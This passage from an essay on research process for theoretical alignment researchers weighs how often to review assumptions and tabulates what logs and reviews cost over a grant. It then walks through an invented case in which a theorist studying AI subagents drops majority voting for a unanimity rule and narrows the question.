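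Constantly questioning assumptions leaves less time for research, though. If a theorist depends on ten assumptions and needs half a day to examine each one properly, a monthly review of them all would take a working week, or nearly a quarter of the theorist's time, not counting the effort of getting back into a half-finished proof. Some results also appear only when someone holds an assumption fixed long enough to see where it leads. Wentworth and Lorell could hardly have developed natural latents if they had reconsidered every week whether abstraction was the right subject.

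A reasonable compromise is to keep a list of assumptions and examine one at each monthly review, starting with the one that would change the research most if it were false. At the quarterly review, the researcher can then check whether any of the others has become harder to believe. The monthly interval is only a guess.

The right amount of doubt also depends on the person. Besides the researchers who get stuck in rabbit holes, Nanda describes others who never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. Advice to question assumptions more often might help the first group but give the second another reason to put off starting.

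Nanda thinks people usually know which way they lean, and the log is a useful check. If the last three months contain one line of inquiry and several extended timeboxes, the researcher probably needs more direction reviews and someone to ask them what they would drop. Someone with twelve plans and two worked examples probably needs fewer reviews, and each could have a strict time limit and end with a task to start the next morning. Nanda, a former pure mathematician, found it hard to get used to acting without knowing the right next step. He points out that a beginner has little to lose from a bad choice, because most of the value of early work comes from what they learn.

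### What the reviews cost

A theorist who works 35 hours a week has 910 hours in a 26-week grant. The table shows the total hours for a full set of logs, check-ins and reviews.

| Activity | Time each | Number | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily log | 10 minutes | 130 | 21.7 |
| Weekly review and check-in | 75 minutes | 26 | 32.5 |
| Monthly review | 2 hours | 6 | 12 |
| Quarterly review | 7 hours | 2 | 14 |
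| **Total** | | | **80.2** |

This comes to about 9% of the grant, or a little over two working weeks. The 75 minutes a week cover a 30-minute call, 30 minutes of rereading the log, and 15 minutes for Nanda's questions.

To make up for the time spent on reviews, the theorist has to get about 10% more done in each of the remaining 830 hours or avoid one wrong turn of about two and a half weeks. The second seems quite achievable, given that Kwa spent about six months on the MIRI project before going part-time. But his case shows only how much time a review might save, since an earlier review might not have changed his mind.

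The same schedule takes up a much larger share of a part-time theorist's hours. Someone working 15 hours a week would spend about a fifth of their working time during the grant on reviews. They could hold the weekly review every two weeks and spend half a day on the quarterly one. A full-time theorist could also merge the second quarterly review with the final report, because both involve reviewing what happened.

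### The invented case: a group that only moves when everyone agrees

At the end of month three, the theorist studying subagents spends a day on the first direction review. The theorist had spent one afternoon searching for restrictions that prevent circles. In the 1940s the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting never goes in a circle if the options fit on a line and each subagent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. With three options, this means that at least one is nobody's last choice, but in case 23, the one with the circle, each option is somebody's last choice.

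Black's condition allows two subagents to have exactly opposite rankings, so it meets the theorist's goal for the grant, but Black published it decades ago. The theorist then spent two months looking for a reason the parts of an AI system would satisfy it, and didn't find one.

The review goes through the five questions. The problem still matters, because people still talk about an AI system's goal as though the system had only one. The majority-voting approach looks much less credible, because none of the three systems the theorist tried satisfied Black's condition. In week four, they had predicted a 60% chance of finding a realistic system that did. Nobody else has published an answer, and the funder still expects a report in month six. The theorist would choose the same question today, but wouldn't start with majority voting.

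The replacement rule is unanimity, under which the group prefers A to B only if every subagent does, and otherwise has no preference between them. Unlike a definition that requires agreement on every pair, this rule can leave some pairs unranked, so the subagents can have different preferences.

These preferences can't go in a circle. Suppose the group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Then every subagent would have all three preferences too, which is impossible because each has a consistent ranking. The same argument works for a circle of any length, so for this rule it also resolves the question about four options that had been open in the log since the first week.

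The drawback is that the group often has no preference. The theorist goes back to the 36 cases and counts the pairs on which all three subagents agree.

| Pairs the group can rank | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Two | 6 |
| One | 12 |
| None | 17 |

The group has a complete ranking only when all three subagents rank the options identically. In case 23 it can't rank any pair. Unanimity therefore avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that always produce a full group ranking.

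The gaps affect what the group does. Suppose it holds one option and swaps only for something it prefers. Under majority voting, the group in case 23 would swap A for C, C for B and B for A, ending where it started. Anyone who charged a small fee for each swap could eventually take all its money. Under unanimity, the group keeps whatever it has. But an observer who saw it keep A might conclude that A was its goal, even though it would also have kept B or C.

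The theorist considers stopping, since unanimity doesn't give a full ranking either. But the original worry was that people might be wrong to talk about a system's goal, and the gaps show where this could happen. A narrower question about the gaps still matters for the same reason as the old one, so the review ends with this note:

- **Decision:** narrow the question.
- **New question:** if a group acts only when all its subagents agree, when does the option it ends up with depend on where it started?
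- **Dropped:** majority voting, and the search for systems that satisfy Black's condition.
- **Prediction:** 70% that I'll have an answer for any number of subagents by the end of month four.
- **Tripwire:** if I don't, I'll spend a morning deciding whether to start the final write-up early, using the 36 cases.
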